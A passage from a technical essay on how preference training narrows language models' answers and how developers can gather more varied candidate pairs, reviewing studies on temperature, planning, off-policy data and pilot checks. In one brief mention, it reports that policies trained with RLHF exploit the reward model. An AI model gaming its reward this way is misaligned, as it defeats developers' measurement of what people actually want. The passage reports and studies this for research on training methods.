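Anthropic's reward model became less accurate on later data. It agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of test pairs from the initial models, 70% of pairs from an intermediate set in which an early reward model had picked the best of several samples, and 67% of pairs from the models trained with RLHF in successive rounds. Anthropic again pointed to the difficulty of telling good answers apart, but more similar answers would have the same effect, and these figures aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

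The rounds still helped. In a controlled experiment, the team trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the initial models and another on an equally large mixture from all three sources, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. Fresh candidates can therefore be useful even when the policy has narrowed, although the mixture was presumably also more varied than data from the initial models alone.

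Later work supports individual steps of the loop. *AIPO* (2024) found that when a model generates both answers in a pair, the chosen and rejected answers are significantly more alike than in pairs from other sources. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) studies a setup where the preferred answers are fixed and the rejected ones come from the model being trained. As the model improves, its answers get closer in quality to the preferred ones. *DIVE* (2025), a paper on models that train on their own answers, says that the loss of variety accumulates over rounds of training.

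In the most direct test, Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama to invent people with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. DPO reduced the variety of its answers, especially when the training pairs came from the current model rather than the initial one. The reward checked only whether the output was in the right format, so every name scored the same. By the formula, training should not have changed the relative odds of the names. It did, which suggests that real training can narrow a policy further than the optimum requires. But the experiment used a single prompt, which may have made collapse unusually easy.

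Whether the effect compounds also depends on which model each round starts from. If developers reuse the trained policy as the new reference model, and the reward gap stays at 0.5, the odds in the toothache example go from 148 to 1 after one round to about 22,000 to 1 after two. If they return to the original reference model each time, the odds stay at 148 to 1. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), researchers repeated DPO from the initial model in every cycle, and the two personality traits they tracked did not grow stronger. This offers some support, but the parallel is loose because they measured traits rather than variety.

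### Where in training the variety goes

Developers usually train a chatbot on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning, before they train it on comparisons. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied how varied the answers were after each training stage of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released the intermediate versions. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning.

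| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

*Changes are in percentage points of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.*

In both versions, supervised fine-tuning removed more variety than DPO did. Think's example answers came from only two other models, which probably explains why it lost so much variety so early. Instruct learned from a broader set and kept more variety until DPO. A third version, RL-Zero, skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning. It kept 93% of the base model's variety but solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

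The base model's 16 answers amounted to about 3.4 distinct answers on average, and the final models' to about 1.8. On the school mathematics problems the figure was 1.3. But the variety of wording stayed the same or increased. On a creative writing task, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Like the two explanations of how to poach an egg, such candidates are worded differently but mean much the same thing, so pairs of them are likely to be near-ties.

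In other measurements, the loss occurs at a different stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After alignment training, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, got answers that all meant the same thing. Results from Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the findings differ because how much variety each stage removes depends on its data and on how much variety is left.

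Olmo's preference pairs came from models, not human annotators, and its reinforcement learning mostly used answers that a program can check. For RLHF itself, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the randomness of responses fell continuously during training at ByteDance. They found that additional rounds of RLHF made policies exploit the reward model less, but they still regarded the loss of variety as a critical limit on further gains.

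### Models that stay varied, or are too varied

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, dispute that mode collapse is inevitable in language models. They divide the average similarity between two of a model's answers to the same prompt by the average similarity between two human answers. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people do, and a ratio below 1 means its answers are too varied compared with people's.

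The study tested four small models that had already learned to follow instructions. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, where a ratio below 1 means the models' solutions were less alike than people's. On three social surveys, three of the four models were too repetitive, with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. In both cases, fine-tuning on enough human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it.

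Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the average similarity of the model's answers and that of people's answers can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that imitates people's answers closely enough must therefore give answers about as varied as theirs. This is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning need not cause collapse. It doesn't carry over to training on comparisons, where the goal is to favour some answers over others. Skobelev and colleagues accept that the effects of such training persist however much preference data developers collect. They do cite an earlier study by Kirk and colleagues in which RLHF reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference to variety in instruction following.

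Repeated preference training doesn't always make a model's answers uniform. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained a model to describe a language model's internal state in words, and ran up to six rounds of DPO, each starting from the previous one. The trained model almost never gave the same generic description for different inputs, though it repeated itself more within each description. However, pairwise feedback needs variety among answers to the same prompt, and a model that answers each prompt differently can still give the same answer every time it sees a particular prompt.

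### When narrowing is wanted

Much of the variety that training removes is not worth keeping. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should be able to recognize it, but shouldn't repeat it in half of its answers.

Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of Olmo's loss of variety came from dropping wrong answers by measuring variety again among only the correct answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing faulty programs. In mathematics, 57% to 64% remained, and on a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained. Creative writing has no correct answer to check against. The final Think and Instruct models both won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model's stories, even though their own stories were much more alike than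 the base model's.

Favouring the majority also makes sense when annotators disagree by mistake. If 80% of labels favour an answer and the other 20% are mistakes, a policy that nearly always gives the majority's answer in effect takes a majority vote. Slocum and colleagues suggest this as one reason their models got worse when they pushed variety too far. But if the other 20% of labels reflect a real preference for something different, the same policy rarely gives those annotators the answer they want. And if the majority is wrong, narrowing makes the error more consistent. On TruthfulQA, taking the most common of 16 answers was less accurate than taking the model's single most likely one, because misconceptions had come to dominate the models' samples.

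Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, accept that a narrow default can be useful when a model knows nothing about the user, as long as the user can override it. For example, an assistant may suggest a recipe with meat, but should switch once it learns that the user is vegan. They trained models to favour one side of everyday dilemmas, such as individual choice against the good of the group. The models soon took that side by default, and with more training they also became worse at taking the other side when told to. The training signal was deliberately one-sided, so ordinary chatbots may lose less of this ability, but developers still can't count on getting the missing kind of answer by asking for it.

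Annotators need varied candidates to compare, but these don't all have to come from the model that users see. A company can release a model that nearly always gives the direct answer about painkillers and still show annotators answers from an earlier snapshot that asks about other medicines first.

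## Getting candidates that differ

Developers can get more varied candidates by changing how they sample from the model, what they ask it for, which models they use, or which answers they pair. Each option has a drawback, usually that the answers are worse or less like those the trained policy will produce.

### Temperature

A language model writes one token, meaning a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the temperature T controls how those scores become probabilities:

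p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At temperature T = 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. Any other temperature raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T, so a temperature above 1 brings the odds closer to even.

After training, the toothache policy gives a direct answer 148 times as often as a response that asks about other medicines. If the first token determines which kind of response the user gets, sampling at temperature 2 reduces the odds to √148, or about 12 to 1, and raises the share of pairs containing both kinds from 1.3% to about 14%.

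Raising the temperature also flattens every other token choice. Suppose the answer is 200 tokens long, and at temperature 1 the odds against a slip, such as a wrong dose or a stray word, are 10,000 to 1 at each token. At temperature 2, those odds fall to 100 to 1.

| Temperature | Odds of a direct answer | Pairs with both kinds | Answers with at least one slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 to 1 | 1.3% | 2% |
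| 1.5 | 28 to 1 | 6.7% | 35% |
| 2 | 12 to 1 | 14% | 86% |

Developers often limit the damage with top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their total probability reaches a cutoff such as 90%. In this example, that cutoff would also remove the answers they are looking for. The first token of a direct answer has 92% of the probability even at temperature 2, so the model would never ask about other medicines.

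*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the trade-off over a narrow range of temperatures. Gemma-2-9B-it, a small chat model, wrote five answers to each prompt, continuing from a few opening tokens supplied by a stronger model. A reward model scored the answers, and the best and worst formed the pair for DPO training.

| Temperature | Reward margin | Policy consistency | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
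| 0.5 | 0.0148 | 0.91 | 70.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.0153 | 0.90 | 71.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.0157 | 0.88 | 72.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.0162 | 0.86 | 70.6% |

The reward margin is the average reward gap between the best and worst answers. Policy consistency measures how probable the text is under the policy, with values near 1 for the policy's typical output. The win rate is the length-corrected score from AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to 805 instructions with those of a version of GPT-4.

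The margin widened by only about 9% from the lowest temperature to the highest, while consistency fell steadily. Wang and colleagues conclude that temperatures can be too low as well as too high. That is plausible, but differences of one or two points on 805 instructions could easily be due to chance, so the table is weak evidence for 0.7 in particular.

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, tried much higher temperatures. They sampled four answers per prompt from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and again trained on the best and worst. The model's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 24.4% before training to 26.9% with answers sampled at temperature 1, 26.8% at temperature 2 and 26.2% at temperature 3. The answers' average reward fell as the temperature rose, and when the researchers read the answers, they found many that were different but worse.

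A high temperature can also produce pairs in which one answer is sound and the other is garbled. The reward gap is then large, but the label isn't useful because it mostly shows that people dislike garbled text.

Developers who draw many answers and keep only the good ones can use more randomness. Slocum and colleagues found that on hard problems, high temperatures made a single answer less accurate but produced fewer duplicates. With enough samples, the best answer was sometimes better than the best from standard DPO, but at very high temperatures it remained worse.

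Another option is to sample each prompt at several temperatures, as Meta's team did when collecting comparisons for Llama 2. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) recommends this for reinforcement learning on tasks a program can check, partly because the best temperature can change during training. With human labels, the reward model could simply learn to recognise high-temperature text if the low-temperature answer nearly always wins. Pairing answers sampled at the same temperature would avoid this.

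### Asking for different approaches

Developers can also prompt the model to give different answers. Li and Khashabi had Llama answer each prompt, then kept asking it for a different answer until they had four. DPO on these answers lowered the model's win rate from 24.4% to 21.4%. One likely reason is that a model that gives its best answer first has to give worse ones afterwards.

Other studies got better results by separating the choice of approach from the writing. *Intent Factored Generation* (Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) has the model write a short plan at a high temperature, then the full answer at a lower one. For the toothache prompt, the plan might be "ask about other medicines" or "recommend ibuprofen". Changing a few words of the plan changes the whole answer, and the answer stays coherent.

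They tested this on 182 competitive programming problems with Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B. With one attempt per problem, the model solved 30 with plans and 34 without. With ten attempts, it solved 55 with plans and 48 without. Planning made the average program slightly worse but made the pool of ten more likely to contain a correct one. Planning with a single temperature for both steps also beat ordinary sampling over five or ten attempts, though by less, so some of the benefit comes from the plan itself.

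Ahmed and colleagues also added keyword plans to a set of human preference data and trained a chat model on it with DPO. For any given level of variety in meaning, a reward model scored this model's answers higher than those of a model trained without plans. But the reward model was trained on the same preference data, so its scores aren't an independent check on quality.

In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) have the model list several approaches to a problem together, then write out each one in a separate call. They tried two kinds of list. One is a tree of decisions, from which the model picks distinct paths. The other is verbalized sampling, in which the model lists options with an estimated probability for each. Zhang and colleagues proposed this method as a remedy for people's bias towards familiar text.

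In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained on its own solutions to programming problems, then tested on new problems that the original model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. Before training, it solved 0.9% of them within eight attempts. Training on four ordinary samples per problem raised this to 1.1%, and raising the sampling temperature to 1.5 brought it to 2.1%. Training on 64 ordinary samples per problem gave 1.8%. Four solutions from the decision tree gave 6.7%, and four from verbalized sampling gave 7.6%.

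These runs kept only correct solutions. When Gurung and colleagues kept only incorrect ones, the two listing methods still reached 5.0% and 5.4%, which suggests that the range of approaches mattered more than whether the solutions were correct.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict Li and Khashabi's, because success within eight attempts rewards variety directly, while AlpacaEval scores a single answer. Gurung and colleagues also chose problems on which the model's usual approach fails, and trained on solutions without any preference labels. Their experiment is good evidence that listing approaches widens a pool more than temperature or extra samples do, but it doesn't show that annotators would learn more from the resulting pairs. The method requires one extra model call per problem.

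In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) have the model write several answers in one pass, so it can see the earlier ones and avoid repeating them. When they trained on a single overall reward, the variety of the answers still stopped growing early on, so they also reward sets of answers that make different trade-offs. This approach requires retraining the policy, whereas the other methods only change how developers sample from it.

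If developers already know which kind of answer is missing, they can write its first few words themselves. Wang and colleagues used the stronger model's opening tokens this way. In one of their examples, the policy refused to give a specific event when prompted for one, but described one in detail when its answer began with "A few years ago". Developers could start a toothache answer with "Are you taking" and let the policy finish it. This forces the one choice that matters and leaves the others at their normal temperature. Policy consistency fell only from 0.91 to 0.90 with the borrowed openings. But Wang and colleagues used them to get better answers, and didn't test how much variety they add.

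### Drawing more samples

Generating text costs much less than paying people to judge it, so developers can sample many answers and show annotators only two. If the odds of a direct answer are 148 to 1, a pool of 16 answers has about a 10% chance of containing both direct and non-direct answers, compared with 1.3% for a pair. A pool needs about 103 answers to have an even chance of containing both.

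Developers still have to find the rare answer in the pool. A common method, used by Wang and colleagues, is to take the answers that an existing reward model scores highest and lowest. Their results improved with more samples and levelled off at around five. Picking the extremes widens the reward gap, but it can miss an answer that asks about other medicines if the reward model wrongly gives little credit for that question. Extra samples are therefore most useful when the kind of answer developers want is uncommon but not nearly absent, and when they have some way to recognise it.

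### Comparing answers to different prompts

Developers can also keep the same pool of candidates and pair answers to different prompts. Sun and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Reward Modeling*, using answers from six language models to two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. In place of a human annotator, they used an existing reward model, which they call the golden model, and added random errors that were more frequent when the two answers' scores were close.

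Each setting used 40,000 labels, either on two answers to the same prompt or on randomly chosen answers to different prompts. Each new reward model then chose the best of 500 answers, and the golden model scored its choices. The reward models trained on pairs of answers to different prompts chose higher-scoring answers.

In one experiment, researchers sampled ten answers per prompt and varied how similar the paired answers were. When they paired the two middle-ranked answers, same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model, and comparing answers across prompts helped a great deal. When they paired the best answer with the worst, comparing across prompts lost most of its advantage but did no obvious harm. The reward gaps in random pairs were close to those in the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that drawing two answers from one model usually produces a near-tie.

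The main weakness of the experiment is its annotator. The golden model scores every answer, so it can easily compare answers to different questions. A person might just choose the answer to the more interesting question.

There is also a statistical problem. Suppose the reward is the quality of the answer plus an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt. For answer A to prompt x₁ and answer B to prompt x₂, the reward gap is then

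quality(A) − quality(B) + c(x₁) − c(x₂)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves that the c terms cancel when the prompts are the same. When the prompts differ, the terms remain, so the labels mix the quality of the answers with people's attitudes to the questions.

Comparing answers to different prompts gives limited information about a trait that all answers to a prompt share. Suppose a headache answer that asks about other medicines is paired with a toothache answer that doesn't. The pair differs in the trait, but a preference for one answer could reflect either the value of asking or a general difference between headache and toothache prompts. With many kinds of prompt, such differences would average out if they were unrelated to the trait. Comparing across prompts looks promising when the answers to each prompt are very similar, but developers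 should first check on a small sample that people can make these judgments.

### Using other models and older versions

Many datasets get variety by sampling answers from several models. UltraFeedback, a widely used set of about 60,000 prompts with AI-labeled answers, samples four of 17 models for each prompt, and the later ActiveUltraFeedback uses a pool of 30. The models can also be closely related. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes collecting preferences from ordinary chatbot users by showing them answers from two models, which may be two versions of one model or two checkpoints from its training.

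That paper also describes how developers can use the difference in strength between the two models to estimate how carefully each user is reading. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often than chance, and users who click at random should not. In training, though, a learner is rewarded for recognising the models' styles, because style helps predict which answer users chose.

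*More is Less* shows that this can fail badly in safety training. The researchers used DPO to train six models of around 7 billion parameters on pairs from different sources for the same 10,000 prompts. They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

Models trained on pairs of their own answers, ranked by a reward model, were the safest. Models were least safe when the rejected answer was their own and the chosen answer came from GPT-4o, a larger model, or a human-labeled dataset. Results were in between when a reward model picked the best and worst answers from a pool of six or 11 models. With GPT-4o's answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, which suggests the models had found an easy way to tell the two sources apart. The source of the pairs made almost no difference to scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests.

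Li and Khashabi got better results by drawing answers with equal probability from the model in training and from a dataset, either UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. They used a reward model to pick the preferred answer, so neither source was favored automatically. Across two starting models and both datasets, the model's own answers and the outside answers worked about equally well on their own. With the same number of training pairs, the mixture scored 1.5 to 5.9 percentage points higher on AlpacaEval than the better of the two.

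The outside answers were also better, and their quality seems to matter more than their variety. The average reward in the mixture was −3.4, compared with −9.4 for Llama's own answers at temperature 1. When Li and Khashabi trained on a selected fraction of the outside pairs, choosing the pairs with the highest rewards usually worked better than choosing those with the least similar answers or the widest reward gaps.

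### The dispute over on-policy data

On-policy candidates match the outputs that the reward model will score, but they are only as good and as varied as the policy. Researchers disagree about whether this match matters more than quality and variety, and their experiments support both views.

Several results favour training a model on its own answers (on-policy data). *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, trained EuroLLM-9B on answers from another model, aya-3B. The gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero, whereas training on its own answers had improved 10 of 14 settings. The paper attributes the difference to the answers' source rather than their quality, although aya-3B is also a smaller model. Wang and colleagues found that Gemma-2 learned more from its own answers than from those of the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, by 0.3 to 3.7 points across all three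 prompt sets they tried. With answers from another large model, Athene-70B, the difference was 11 points.

One reason to use outside data is that on-policy data leaves some answers out. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, a DPO update doesn't change how the policy handles an answer that never appears in the data, even if the policy handles it badly. In a real network, labels do affect similar answers. When Kim and colleagues trained a model on a single pair, it also became more likely to give an answer close in meaning to the chosen one. But this effect offers little help with an answer unlike anything in the data.

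Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, tested both kinds of data on three models. The outside answers came from UltraFeedback, and one automatic preference model labeled both kinds. The table gives the change in AlpacaEval win rate, in percentage points, after one round of DPO.

| Model | Win rate before | With its own answers | With outside answers |
|---|---|---|---|
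| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | +9.5 | +3.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | +5.6 | +12.7 |
| Zephyr-7B after a round on outside answers | 20.8% | +12.5 | +3.0 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | −1.6 | +0.2 |

They explain this by dividing training into two stages. Early on, a model rarely produces good answers, so it needs varied examples to learn what people like. Later, it can find good answers by itself and benefits more from quality. To separate the effect of variety from that of the data's source, they also trained Zephyr on answers from Llama-3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. The Llama-3 answers added 5.4 points in the first round, about as many as Zephyr's own answers, and 8.6 points in the second, far more than UltraFeedback's 3.0.

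This is the clearest evidence here that variety itself can help, since the more varied set won in the first round despite its lower quality. The evidence comes from one model and one pair of datasets, but it fits another of Wang and colleagues' results, in which Mistral-Base, a model with little previous training, did much better with Qwen's answers than with its own.

Sun, Li and colleagues also propose a simple test for choosing between the model's own answers and outside answers. For each prompt, developers take two answers from each source, compare each of the model's answers with each outside answer, and train on whichever source wins more often. For the three models, before and after a first round of training, the test picked the better source in eight of nine cases. In effect, it measures only which source gives better answers, so it can't show whether either source covers the behaviour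 developers want to learn about.

The task may also matter. In Li and Khashabi's breakdown by task, Llama's own answers gave better results than outside answers in mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0 points). Outside answers were better for creative writing (by 2.9 points) and personal recommendations (by 3.3 points). This makes sense, since open-ended requests have many good answers and a single model may produce only a few of them. These differences are uncertain because each category is only part of an 805-question test.

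A 2026 survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, reaches a similar position to Sun, Li and colleagues. It finds that outside data is most useful for introducing behaviour the model lacks, and that on-policy data is often necessary afterwards to correct the model's own behaviour. The evidence mostly supports this order. However, nearly all of these experiments used automatic labels and DPO, and evaluated the trained policy, so they are much weaker evidence of how well a reward model would learn from people's comparisons of the same answers.

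### Choosing a method

The right method depends mainly on what the current pool lacks.

- When the wanted kind of answer turns up now and then, developers can draw more samples at a moderate temperature and search the pool for it. Raising the temperature further risks filling the pool with errors.
- When answers differ in wording but take the same approach, it makes sense to have the model list approaches or write plans first, then write out each answer separately.
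- If developers can name the missing behaviour, they can supply its opening words or sample from an older version of the model that still shows it.
- A weak or lightly trained model will probably gain from better outside answers. Each source should win some comparisons and lose others, so that style doesn't give away the preferred answer.
- For a strong model, its own answers are the safer base, especially in safety training. For open-ended tasks, an even mixture with good outside answers is worth testing.
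- If the answers to each prompt remain nearly identical, developers can try comparing answers to different prompts, after a pilot with real annotators.

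## Checking the candidates before paying for labels

Bad labels are hard to spot once developers have trained a reward model on them, so it is worth checking the candidate pool before annotators see it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 10% of the training pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons, and the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Cheap checks can measure whether the candidates differ, but only a pilot with real annotators shows whether people can judge the difference.

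### Comparing the texts

Developers can start by counting shared words. One common measure divides the number of distinct words that appear in both answers by the number that appear in either. It takes little computation and finds copies, but it is a poor measure of meaning. The safe and unsafe versions of the bleach sentence share seven of nine distinct words, or 78%, and the overlap would be close to 100% if they appeared in long answers that were otherwise identical. Two explanations of how to poach an egg might share far fewer words and still be a near-tie.

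Embeddings deal with rewording better. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

This is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, applied it to four public preference datasets. HH-RLHF, whose answers come from one family of models, had many more very similar pairs than UltraFeedback. But using many models doesn't guarantee variety. Similar pairs still outnumbered dissimilar ones in a dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots, even though it drew on a much wider set of models than the other three.

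They then trained reward models only on pairs with a similarity below 0.8 and compared them with reward models trained on random samples of the same size. Training on the dissimilar pairs often helped a model with 350 million parameters but made little difference for models with a billion or more.

Shen, Sharma and Qin suggest that their embedding model, which has at most 33 million parameters, may be too crude to measure what matters for a much larger reward model. The value of a pair may also depend on what the reward model has already learned. The cutoff would throw out pairs like the bleach example along with the true duplicates. Embedding similarity therefore looks useful for removing near-copies and comparing whole pools, but weak as a rule for choosing pairs.

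Neither measure detects missing behaviour, such as the question about other medicines in the toothache example. Developers can check for a trait by counting how many pools contain answers both with and without it, but only if they have thought of that trait.

### The spread of reward-model scores

Developers who already have a reward model can score every candidate and see how far apart the scores are. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) calculates that the expected share of correct labels depends on the variance of the rewards multiplied by the square of the annotators' ability. This share is 72.5% when the product is 2, 77.8% when it is 4 and 84.3% when it is 10, so more varied candidates can improve labels as much as better annotators can.

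Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, propose a measure that fits the Bradley–Terry model more closely. Preference variance is the variance of the predicted preference probability over pairs of answers to one prompt. For n answers with scores r:

PVar = [1 / (n(n − 1))] · Σ (σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) − ½)², summed over all i ≠ j

Each pair counts in both orders, so the average probability is always ½. The measure is therefore the average squared distance from ½, which can't exceed 0.25.

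Suppose three answers score 0, 1 and 3.

1. The gaps are 1, 2 and 3, so the predicted preferences are 0.731, 0.881 and 0.953.
2. Their squared distances from ½ are 0.053, 0.145 and 0.205.
3. The average is 0.134.

| Scores in the pool | Preference variance |
|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 | 0.003 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 0.134 |
| 3, 3, 3, −7 | 0.125 |

The last pool has three equally good answers and one terrible one. It gets almost the same value as the second pool, although annotators would learn little from it except that people dislike the terrible answer.

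Guo and colleagues justify the measure with a bound on the gradient, which determines how far a training step moves the policy:

‖gradient of the DPO loss‖ ≤ C · PVar^(1/3)

C depends on β, on the length of the answers and on how sensitive the model's outputs are to its weights. The proof splits the pairs into those with a preference within some distance c of ½ and the rest. The first group's contribution is at most proportional to c. By Chebyshev's inequality, the second group makes up at most PVar/c² of all pairs. Choosing c to minimise the total gives a bound proportional to the cube root of PVar. The bound differs by a factor of about 3.6 between the first two pools in the table.

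The theorem wrongly implies that DPO could never start training. Its bound uses the preference variance implied by the policy's own rewards, β log(π/π₀). At the start of DPO the policy and the reference model are identical, so these rewards are all 0 and the bound forces the gradient to be 0 too. The problem arises because the proof draws the chosen and rejected answers independently from the policy, which leaves the labels out of the calculation.

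With the labels included, the average gradient at the start of training depends on how far people's preferences are from ½. In practice, Guo and colleagues estimate this distance by computing preference variance with a separate reward model, so their practical measure is better founded than the theorem. But the measure concerns averages, and the gradients from near-ties cancel only over many labels.

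In the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote five answers per prompt and a reward model scored them. Training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance beat training on a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points on length-corrected AlpacaEval across all four combinations of model and dataset.

Guo and colleagues also trained on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance, using the dataset's existing labels. The table gives win rates in per cent. Arena-Hard is a set of especially difficult prompts.

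| Training data | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| Top 10% of prompts | 34.3 | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| All prompts, best checkpoint | 32.5 | 36.5 | 29.1 |
| All prompts, end of training | 32.5 | 36.4 | 28.8 |

The top 10% of prompts beat the full set on every measure, but the standard errors are typically one to two points, so it's safer to say that they did about as well. It is also unclear how much selecting by preference variance helped, because there was no comparison with a random 10%. Shen, Sharma and Qin found that around 10% of a preference dataset can be enough even without careful selection. Guo and colleagues call the labels human annotations, but UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model.

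The more basic limitation is that preference variance misses differences between answers that the reward model ignores. If the reward model gives no credit for asking about other medicines, a prompt whose answers differ mainly in whether they ask gets a low variance. Developers then skip that prompt, although a label could correct the reward model's mistake. Prompts chosen with reward models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters all gave better results than prompts chosen for the widest reward gap. But the three reward models belong to one family, so they could easily ignore the same differences.

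### A pilot with real annotators

A pilot doesn't depend on a reward model. Suppose two annotators with the same preferences judge each pair, and each picks the better answer with probability p. They agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Under Bradley–Terry, two annotators who label the same pair agree 50% of the time at a reward gap of 0.1, 61% at a gap of 1, 79% at 2 and 85% at 2.4. The 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's annotators would correspond to a gap of about 1.6 if every pair had the same gap. With 200 pairs labelled twice, the agreement rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a pool of near-ties from one with moderate gaps.

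Low agreement can have other causes. To tell them apart, developers can show some pairs to the same annotator again with the order reversed, and mix in a few pairs where one answer is obviously better.

- If annotators contradict themselves on the pilot pairs but get the obvious ones right, the candidates are probably too alike.
- If they get the obvious pairs wrong too, the annotators or the instructions are a more likely cause.
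- If each annotator is consistent but they disagree with one another, they want different things or understand the instructions differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues stress that repeated items can't distinguish between the two explanations in the last case. A person who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive can both answer repeated items consistently, so developers would have to ask them what they were judging.

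A tie option makes the results easier to interpret, because when annotators must pick a winner, indifference and disagreement can both produce an even split. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes shared indifference, where many annotators choose "tie", from disagreement, where some annotators firmly prefer one answer and some firmly prefer the other.

The tie rate also depends on the prompts. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, in which 30–40% of the votes were ties. Ties were 37% more likely than average on prompts that GPT-4.1 rated very easy and 35% more likely on those it rated highly objective. The gap between the two models' overall ratings made almost no difference. This makes sense, since a strong model and a weak one can give the same correct answer to an easy question. Developers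 comparing two ways of sampling should therefore use the same prompts for both.

### Learning which pairs people can judge

Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, went further and used people's undecided answers to train a robot to produce behaviours that people could tell apart. To test what people can judge, they first showed five participants 105 pairs of videos of a simulated four-legged robot walking with its body at one of five heights and one of five tilts. A reference video showed the target, a level body 45 cm off the ground. Participants picked the video closer to the target or chose "Can't decide".

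Each video's error combined its distance from the target in height and in tilt, each as a fraction of that feature's range. The researchers used the difference between two videos' errors to measure how easy the pair should be to judge, and called this preference discriminability. For example, a level robot at 53 cm has an error of 0.14 and a robot at 61 cm with an 8-degree tilt has an error of 0.57, so the pair's discriminability is 0.43. Level robots at 37 cm and 53 cm look quite different, but both are 8 cm from the target, so their discriminability is 0.

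When the difference was smallest, participants couldn't decide on about 60% of the pairs. Above a difference of 0.4, all five could always decide. When they chose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level and always right above 0.3.

DAPPER builds on these answers in a loop:

1. Train a new policy from scratch on the current reward.
2. Pair its behaviour with that of earlier policies, and collect ten answers, with "Can't decide" allowed.
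3. Update the reward model on the pairs that the annotator could decide. Train a second model, the discriminator, on all the answers to predict whether a person can decide.
4. Train the next policy on a mixture of 40% predicted preference and 60% predicted discriminability from earlier policies.

Bıyık and colleagues showed that choosing pairs by information gain also favours those that people can judge easily, but this method only chooses among existing candidates, while DAPPER generates new ones. DAPPER also uses the discriminator to choose which earlier policy to compare, giving each a weight of exp(0.001 · D), where D is the predicted probability that a person can decide. The policy with the highest D is therefore at most 0.1% more likely to be chosen than the one with the lowest, so nearly all of the discriminator's benefit must come from step 4.

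To compare methods, the researchers replaced people with a program that couldn't decide below a threshold of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. They report that DAPPER needed about a tenth as many queries as earlier methods. At the highest threshold, removing the discriminability reward more than tripled the number of queries DAPPER needed. The standard method, which keeps updating a single policy, failed to learn the target within 2,000 queries.

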